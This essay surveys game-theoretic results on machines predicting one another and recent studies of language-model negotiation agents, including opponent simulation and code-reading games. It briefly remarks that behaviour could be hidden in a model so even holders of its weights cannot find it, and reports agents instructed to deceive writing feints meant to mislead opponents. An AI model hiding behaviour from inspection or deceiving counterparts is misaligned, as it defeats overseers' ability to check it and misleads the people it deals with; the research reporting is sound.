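Game theorists have more exact results for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the other side's move determines the next state. The usual test is matching pennies, the number-guessing game with only two options, heads and tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise.

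Suppose a small machine has two states, one that plays heads and one that plays tails. It starts with heads, switches after each loss and stays after each win. Its opponent, the matcher, isn't given this rule. The matcher guesses a pattern, plays to match it, and tries another when it loses.

| Round | Pattern the matcher expects | Matcher shows | Small machine shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
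| 1 | Always heads | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
| 2 | Always heads | Heads | Tails | Small machine |
| 3 | Always tails | Tails | Tails | Matcher |
| 4 | Always tails | Tails | Heads | Small machine |
| 5 | Heads, tails, heads, tails | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
| 6 | Heads, tails, heads, tails | Tails | Tails | Matcher |

The matcher now wins every later round. It never had to learn how the small machine responds to a win, because the small machine no longer wins. A machine with n states that keeps losing must return to an earlier state within n rounds, and it then repeats the same cycle. A two-state machine has only six possible losing patterns: always heads, always tails, alternating from heads, alternating from tails, heads once and then always tails, and tails once and then always heads.

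Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, builds a general matcher on this idea. There are about 10^24 different machines with ten states, but they have fewer than 37,000 losing patterns between them. The right pattern can still fail if the matcher tries it when the small machine is in the wrong state, so Makarov repeats each pattern many times in a random order and proves that some order beats every small machine. For ten states, his formulas give a matcher with about 755 million states, which may lose tens of millions of rounds before it starts winning every round.

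An earlier method, from Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991), goes through complete machines, rather than losing patterns, one at a time. In matching pennies it needs n^(2n+2) × 2^n states, or about 10^25 for ten-state opponents. Makarov also proves that any matcher that beats every n-state machine needs at least about 2^n states. When n is 10, his argument gives a minimum of 990.

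### How much larger is large enough

The small player can defend itself against a moderately larger opponent by choosing its machine at random before play starts. Suppose the small machine has n states and the large one has f(n), with f(n) at least n. Ben-Porath proves that if log f(n) divided by n tends to zero as n grows, the average payoff in any zero-sum game tends to what equally matched players would get, which is zero in matching pennies. So a machine with n² states, or even n^100, loses its advantage as n grows.

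In the proof, the small player draws a random list of n moves and repeats it forever. Suppose the list is 100 coin tosses. An opponent with 1,000 states can start a pass through the list in at most 1,000 ways. Each has about a 3 in 10 million chance of matching 75 or more of the tosses, so the chance that any of them does is below 0.03%. To win every round, the opponent has to store the whole list, and 100 coin tosses have 2^100 possible outcomes.

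Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, show how large a machine must be to predict a smaller one fully. Let k be the number of states of the small machine, m the number of states of the large one, and a the number of moves available to whichever player has fewer. The large machine's average payoff approaches what it would get by seeing every opposing move in advance, whatever the payoffs of the game, if and only if the lower limit of (log m)/k as k grows is at least log a. Roughly, m has to reach a^k, which is 2^k in matching pennies and 3^k in rock-paper-scissors. In matching pennies, a large machine with about 1.999^k states falls slightly short of winning every round, and how much it can win with, say, 1.3^k states is an open problem.

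An exponential gap in states can be a small gap in memory. A machine with 2^100 states has 100 bits of memory, about enough to store the list of tosses. But the gap grows quickly with the small machine's memory. A device with one kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 states, so an opponent that had to beat every machine of that size would need about 10^2466 bits. Hibbard's source estimates the capacity of the universe at 10^90 bits.

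Nearly all of this overhead comes from not knowing how the small machine works. Makarov gives figures for matchers that know more, shown here for a small machine with 100 states.

| What the matcher knows | States it needs |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the starting state | At most 100 |
| Everything except the starting state | At most 10,000 |
| Only that the machine has 100 states | At least about 10^30 |

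Even the 10,000 may be too high, because in his tests with machines of one to four states, the best matcher never needed more states than its opponent. Knowing the other side's design therefore helps far more than having extra states. Even with that knowledge, a matcher with ten states can't win every round against a known list of 1,000 random tosses, because as long as it kept winning, it would have to start repeating its moves within ten rounds.

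These results also cover only the long-run average, which ignores losses while the large machine is still learning. Neyman and Spencer say that nobody has worked out how long the learning takes when the large machine is near the threshold. When the opponent has unlimited size, the known proof works only if the number of rounds grows faster than k log k, and Neyman conjectures that with far fewer rounds the opponent gains nothing. For a small machine with k = 1,000 states, k log k is around 10,000. A negotiation lasts perhaps a dozen messages, so a simulator with no access to the other agent would have little chance to learn this way.

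### Dice and secret seeds

The small machine is vulnerable because its current state determines its move. If it chose each move by tossing a fair coin, it would break even on average against an opponent of any size. Private dice similarly protect a robot in a single game of rock-paper-scissors.

Equilibrium play in matching pennies takes one random bit per round. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) proves that a player with fewer than (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds can lose an average of at least γ per round to an opponent with unlimited compute. With just under 80 bits for 100 rounds, for example, the player would lose about 20 in total.

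The opponent in the proof knows the player's program but not its random bits. It lists every way the bits could have come out, which gives nearly 2^80 possible versions of the player. In each round it bets on the move that most of the remaining versions would make, then eliminates those that would have moved differently from the player. If the versions split evenly, the opponent has no edge in that round, but it eliminates half of them and so learns one bit. If they all agree, it wins for certain and learns nothing. In between, its expected winnings plus the bits it expects to learn add up to at least one. It learns fewer than 80 bits in total, so its expected winnings over 100 rounds must be more than 20.

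Listing 2^80 possibilities (about 10^24) takes a great deal of computation, which suggests another defence. A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, a program can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that an opponent cannot tell from coin tosses, provided the opponent's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. Budinich and Fortnow prove that, between players with this limit, a small fraction of the usual random bits is enough for a near-equilibrium if and only if one-way functions exist. Much of cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

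With a 128-bit seed, an opponent testing a trillion seeds a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, assuming the generator has no weakness that allows a shortcut. A small machine can run such a generator, and could use it to remain unpredictable to a far larger machine that knew its whole design except the seed. The automata results don't reflect this because they ignore time. A matcher that lacks only the starting state can have fairly few states, but it may have to lose a round for each wrong guess, and 2^128 rounds would take far too long to play.

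Extra compute can also replace random bits. Under a further assumption about hard problems, Budinich and Fortnow show that a player that can run for longer than its opponent needs only a number of random bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, log n is about 20. Even with few seeds to check, the opponent lacks the compute to run the generator that turns them into moves. Only the party with more compute can use this defence.

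Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the results beyond matching pennies. In any two-player zero-sum game that requires randomising, near-equilibrium play between players with unlimited compute takes a number of random bits proportional to the number of rounds. If one-way functions don't exist, the same is true of exact equilibria between players with realistic compute, because an opponent could work out a player's seed from past moves and predict a later one. The gain they prove comes from a single round, so an extra 0.5 in that round raises the average over 100 rounds by only 0.005. They leave open whether a fast opponent could win a fixed amount in every round.

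Bargaining is not zero-sum, and Hubáček and colleagues find that many non-zero-sum games need far less randomness. If each player has some equilibrium of the single game that gives it a higher payoff than the minimum the others could force on it, then a fixed number of random bits is enough for any number of rounds. They relate this to the folk theorems, in which the threat of punishment keeps players to a plan. Two agents that deal with each other repeatedly can therefore safely be more predictable than opponents in a guessing contest.

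Cryptographic theory also suggests that a developer could hide behaviour in some kinds of model so well that even a far larger machine with access to the weights could not find it.

### Larger in what sense

The automata theorems measure size in states, and a language model's parameter count is a poor guide to how many states it has. Suppose a model reads at most 1,000 tokens of context, chooses from a vocabulary of 50,000 and always takes its most likely token. It is then a finite automaton whose state is the text in its context, with about 10^4,699 possible states. Any other such model with the same vocabulary and context length has the same number, whether it has a billion parameters or a trillion. A large model and a small one can therefore be the same size in states, and neither has nearly enough to guarantee a win over the other.

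Running a copy is enough to predict a model, because its weights file is a short description of an enormous automaton. Theorems about unknown machines have to cover every possible automaton, including ones that only store a long list of coin tosses, and a model with far fewer parameters than states can implement only a tiny fraction of those automata. In these games, a larger machine without the smaller one's weights is therefore guaranteed to predict it only if the larger machine has exponentially more states and plays for long enough, and the smaller one cannot use fresh randomness or a secret seed. A party that holds the weights doesn't need exponentially more states, but it still has to run them.

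Worst-case theorems are little help in judging how predictable a typical neural network is. Training tends to make a network respond in similar ways to similar inputs, which may let a much smaller model predict most of its choices, just as Legg's simple predictor could learn some very complex sequences. Legg's contrary program, by contrast, was built specifically to defy one predictor. A firm can't infer from these examples how often its small model would correctly predict a large company's agent, so it would have to compare the model's predictions with the agent's choices on the kinds of offers it plans to make.

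## Language models that rehearse a negotiation

A language model can rehearse a negotiation without its counterpart's weights if it has a record of the counterpart's past bargaining. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, built an agent that does this. Before each turn, it tries several messages on a second language model that imitates the other side, then sends the one that leads to the best simulated deal.

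They tested the agent in two games, each played repeatedly against the same opponent. In the buyer-seller game, an item costs the seller 43 to make and the buyer can spend up to 63. Each side knows only its own number. The two sides have ten turns to agree on a price, which divides a gain of 20 between them, and they get nothing if they fail. In the resource exchange game, one agent holds 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and values each X at 0.5 and each Y at 2.5. The other agent's holdings and values are the reverse. Swapping one X for one Y earns each agent 2, so both gain 50 if they swap 25 of each.

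### An imitator that learns from earlier talks

The method adapts fictitious play, a learning rule that game theorists have studied since 1951. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies has shown heads in 7 of the last 10 rounds. A player using fictitious play assumes that the chance of heads is 70% and chooses the best response. The smooth version adds a little random noise to the player's estimates, which makes the player harder to exploit. The player's average payoff is then guaranteed to approach what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. The maximum shortfall under this guarantee halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The guarantee does not account for how the opponent might have reacted to different actions.

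An opponent in a conversation rarely sends the same message twice, so counting past moves doesn't work. Liu and colleagues instead give a language model the rules and the transcripts of earlier negotiations, and tell it to summarise the opponent's habits and then answer as the opponent would. The model learns only from this context, and its weights don't change.

To choose a message, the agent's model generates five strategies, such as tit for tat or an even split, and writes a message for each. The agent's model and the imitator then simulate the rest of the negotiation from each message. In an invented example, a seller compares two messages. If it asks for 60, the simulated talks end at 54, a profit of 11. If it calls 58 its final offer, the imitator walks away. The seller therefore asks for 60 and repeats the process after the real buyer replies. Generating N answers and keeping the best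 is called best-of-N sampling.

The imitator is instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent whenever it is unsure. This would be risky in a single negotiation, because a search for the best offer already tends to pick offers that the imitator overrates. In a repeated game the agent can recover, because the real opponent's refusal goes into the transcript and the imitator can learn from it.

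Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in the imitator's estimate of a plan's payoff. If the imitator's probability for any set of replies is within five percentage points of the true one at each of the opponent's turns, then over five turns the estimate is off by at most 25% of the highest possible payoff. The paper gives the same limit for the loss from choosing the wrong plan, but that loss can be twice as large. For example, a real buyer might accept one wording of an offer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, while the imitator puts both at about 50% and slightly prefers the second. Each estimate is off by about ten points, but choosing the second wording lowers the chance of a sale by twenty. The limit is also too loose to be useful for free text, because it counts differences in wording as errors.

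### What the rehearsals gained

The opponent in the main tests was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also kept a record of earlier talks. Liu and colleagues ran their method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as the agent and compared each with the same model playing normally. In the buyer-seller game, the gain ranged from 2.8 points for Claude as seller to 18.5 for Qwen as seller. The results table has no units, but the gains are probably percentages of the 20 at stake, so 18.5 points would be worth about 3.7 in price.

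The researchers also tried other ways of using extra compute. The table below shows the gains in the buyer-seller game, averaged over the three models in both roles.

| How the agent chooses a message | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| A judge model picks from several candidates, with no simulation | 5.6 |
| The agent imagines all the conversations within one long reply | 3.4 |
| The agent rehearses candidates sampled in the ordinary way | 2.0 |
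| The agent rehearses candidates based on different strategies | 9.0 |

Much of the benefit seems to come from having several different messages to choose from. Rehearsal added an average of 3.4 points to what a judge achieved without it. The gain was 0.4 points for Qwen as seller and 6 for Qwen as buyer. When the candidate messages were ordinary samples, which tend to resemble each other, rehearsal did worse than the judge. Each average comes from six results with margins of error of one to three points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

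In the exchange game, the full method did best in five of six comparisons. The exception was Llama moving second, where other methods helped it more. With Gemini as the agent, the full method also helped against other opponents, by 5.4 to 6.9 points as buyer and 4.1 to 5.2 points as seller.

The gains levelled off as the number of candidates rose.

| Candidates per turn | Gemini | Claude | Qwen | Llama |
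|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 12.1 | 4.7 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 12.9 | 3.7 | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 14.6 |

Using four candidates took 6 to 13 times as many tokens as normal play, depending on the model, and using ten took 13 to 29 times as many. For Gemini and Qwen, going from four to ten candidates brought no clear improvement, so a party with far more compute would have gained little by adding candidates. It could instead have the agent rehearse its own later moves inside each simulation, but Liu and colleagues mostly avoided this because the computation grows exponentially with the number of layers.

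When both agents in the exchange game used the method, their combined gains were higher than when only one or neither did. Each side earns more by finding better trades, so rehearsal by one side does not have to hurt the other.

None of these agents had its opponent's weights. Claude, for example, imitated Gemini from transcripts. When both sides were Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent could have used its opponent's own model as the imitator, but the researchers used the smaller Flash-Lite to avoid "self-modeling bias". To check the imitator, they ran the real opponent and compared which candidate message each ranked best. The two agreed more often as the record of past talks grew.

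### Does the larger model win?

Larger models tend to get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail. In a separate test with six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger versions generally did better as buyers and as sellers.

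Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weak agent costs its owner by comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, buyers got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average payment by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with a weaker model lowered it by 7% to 14%.

The paper describes the second result as the seller earning up to 14% less, but this is the fall in price, and profit would fall much more. If a seller's cost were 80% of the original price, a 14% lower price would cut the profit by 70%. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive homes dominate these figures.

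The choice of seller affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5 as seller, the discount differed by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers. With GPT-3.5 as buyer, the gap between sellers was 14.9 points.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied more than 30 models in over 5,000 games about sharing out items, negotiating treaties and funding public projects. They measured capability by Elo ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. More capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker counterparts, so selecting a more capable agent did not always leave both sides better off. When the agents' interests conflicted strongly, greater capability did not consistently bring better results.

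The type of game affected how much the stronger agent could take, although the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that gaps in capability affected treaty bargaining less than the other two games. An earlier Princeton thesis, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), found some of the strongest signs of exploitation in its treaty game. The thesis measured exploitation against fairness standards such as the Nash bargaining solution. In the public-projects game, the agents' main difficulty was coordinating on which projects to fund.

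These two studies rank models by size or general ability and don't identify which abilities produce the better deals. A stronger model might predict the other side better, argue more persuasively or make fewer mistakes.

### Talking, discipline and prediction

Mistakes explain some of the gap. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in 11.8% of cases and to sell below cost in 7.9%, while OpenAI's o4-mini sold below cost in only 0.3%. Some buyers told the seller their budget when asked, although their instructions said not to unless necessary, and then accepted prices above retail. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less hard, and the average discount varied by nearly nine points across budgets. An owner could find many of these weaknesses by rehearsing with its agent before sending it out.

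The way an agent talks can also change the outcome. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that feigning desperation or acting aggressively could substantially raise a model's win rate. Liu and colleagues tested seven prompts against each other, including ones for a cunning, a desperate and a fair-minded negotiator, and none did best against every opponent.

They also prove that no fixed strategy can be best against everyone. The proof uses an opponent that accepts an offer only if it comes with one particular message, the one the strategy is least likely to send. An agent that knew this could take the whole gain, while one that didn't would almost always fail. Real agents are rarely this odd, but whether begging or bullying works better does depend on the opponent, and a rehearsal could help an agent choose.

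A negotiator can also be good at reaching agreement but slow. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models bargaining over supply contracts with an ideal bargainer that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of cases and, ignoring the cost of delay, achieved 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for the ideal bargainer. With the cost of delay included, the models achieved 66.2% of the possible gains, compared with 96.4% for the ideal bargainer. A party that had rehearsed beforehand might be able to open with terms the other side would accept, but the study did not test this.

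Zhang and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget did not consistently improve models' results. In the buyer-seller game run by Liu and colleagues, a reasoning mode raised Qwen's result as seller by 11.2 points but lowered Claude's by 1.5. Rehearsing varied messages improved every model's result in both roles, although in some cases by little more than the margin of error. Similarly, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* that their agent plays better when it has more computing time to simulate possible futures before each move. They tested it with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

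### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent can predict its counterpart well and still bargain badly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that better-informed agents often got little in return for their concessions. In its experiment, two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, model, colour and warranty. The researchers randomly set how much each side valued each term. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, to one or to both, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

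The table gives each side's average result on a scale where 0 is its walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The standard errors are between 0.012 and 0.019, so the buyer's gain is clearer than the seller's loss. The buyer's own list gave it 0.016 more, which could easily be due to chance.

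The informed agents had understood the lists. Another language model read their reasoning and checked their beliefs about the other side's five main priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time. But the informed agents used the information poorly. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different car models, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on which term they disagreed about. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior didn't get a meaningfully higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

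The researchers then told the agents that before each offer they should name something to give and something to ask for. Informed agents that did this failed to reach a deal 20% of the time, up from 13%, and their deals were no more efficient. The individual proposals made sense, but the agents didn't connect them into a plan.

In Liu and colleagues' method, by contrast, a program chooses the message with the highest simulated payoff, so the model doesn't have to work out how to use its prediction. This may be why knowledge of the opponent helped there but not in the car negotiations. The two experiments used different games and models, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* recommends an explicit search over sequences of offers as one possible remedy.

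### Reading the other side's program

Short programs are easier to predict than neural networks, and some language models predict them fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 239 human-written programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models to read each program and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

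The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the programs' comments and descriptive class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. On the original programs, asking Mistral Small, an earlier and smaller relative of Mistral Small 4, to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 40% to 80%. With step-by-step reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 75%, and the 72-billion-parameter version, about ten times larger, reached 84%.

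Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds. A player that could run its opponent's code would therefore predict every non-random program correctly, with very little computation and no need for a capable model to read the code.

They then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing each other's previous code. The programs also received the opponent's current code as input. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception and others to deceive where it helped.

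The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first match. The agents still reacted to each other by rewriting their programs between matches. A judge model classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as having no link to the opponent's previous program. Only agents told to deceive regularly wrote feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead its reader, and these agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

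One deceptive agent came close to rehearsal in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. Its program simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result. The program had the opponent's actual code but simulated a simple greedy player instead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful ones became more common. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could persist. So the same ability to read code can lead to different outcomes, depending on the game and on which agents are common at the start.

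### The experiment with real weights

No bargainer in these experiments chose its offers by running its opponent's actual weights. Liu and colleagues came closest by running the real opponent to score their imitator. They could extend this by having the agent send the message that does best against a copy of the real opponent and recording how much more it earns.

A fuller test could use Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 4, which anyone can download, in the buyer-seller game. The seller would choose from the same five candidate messages in every condition, so that only its way of predicting the buyer changed:

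- a judge model picks the message, with no simulation
- the seller rehearses with an imitator trained on past transcripts
- the seller runs the buyer's weights with a guessed budget
- the seller runs the buyer's weights with its full instructions, including the real budget

Comparing the second and third conditions would show what the weights add to a record of past behaviour. The weights should help most in the first negotiation, when the imitator has no transcripts to learn from. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much the private briefing protects the buyer. Repeating the test with the models swapped would show whether the smaller party gains as much from rehearsal as the larger one.

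The experiment would need more negotiations than the ten runs Liu and colleagues averaged. If results typically varied by 20 points from one negotiation to the next, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 250 negotiations in each condition. It would still be cheap. With five candidates at each of the seller's five turns, a negotiation would need at most 125 messages for the candidates and simulations. At 1,500 tokens each, these would cost about 40 cents at Mistral's rental price for Large 4, not counting the text the models read.

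The researchers would also have to let the buyer's side respond. They could tell the buyer agent's owner that the seller may rehearse, let the owner rewrite the agent's instructions, and repeat all four conditions. An owner might tell the agent to refuse any price above 50, which would leave the seller with 7 of the 20 at stake. The researchers could also compare how often the copy and the live agent each accept the same offer, in case the copy detects the rehearsal.
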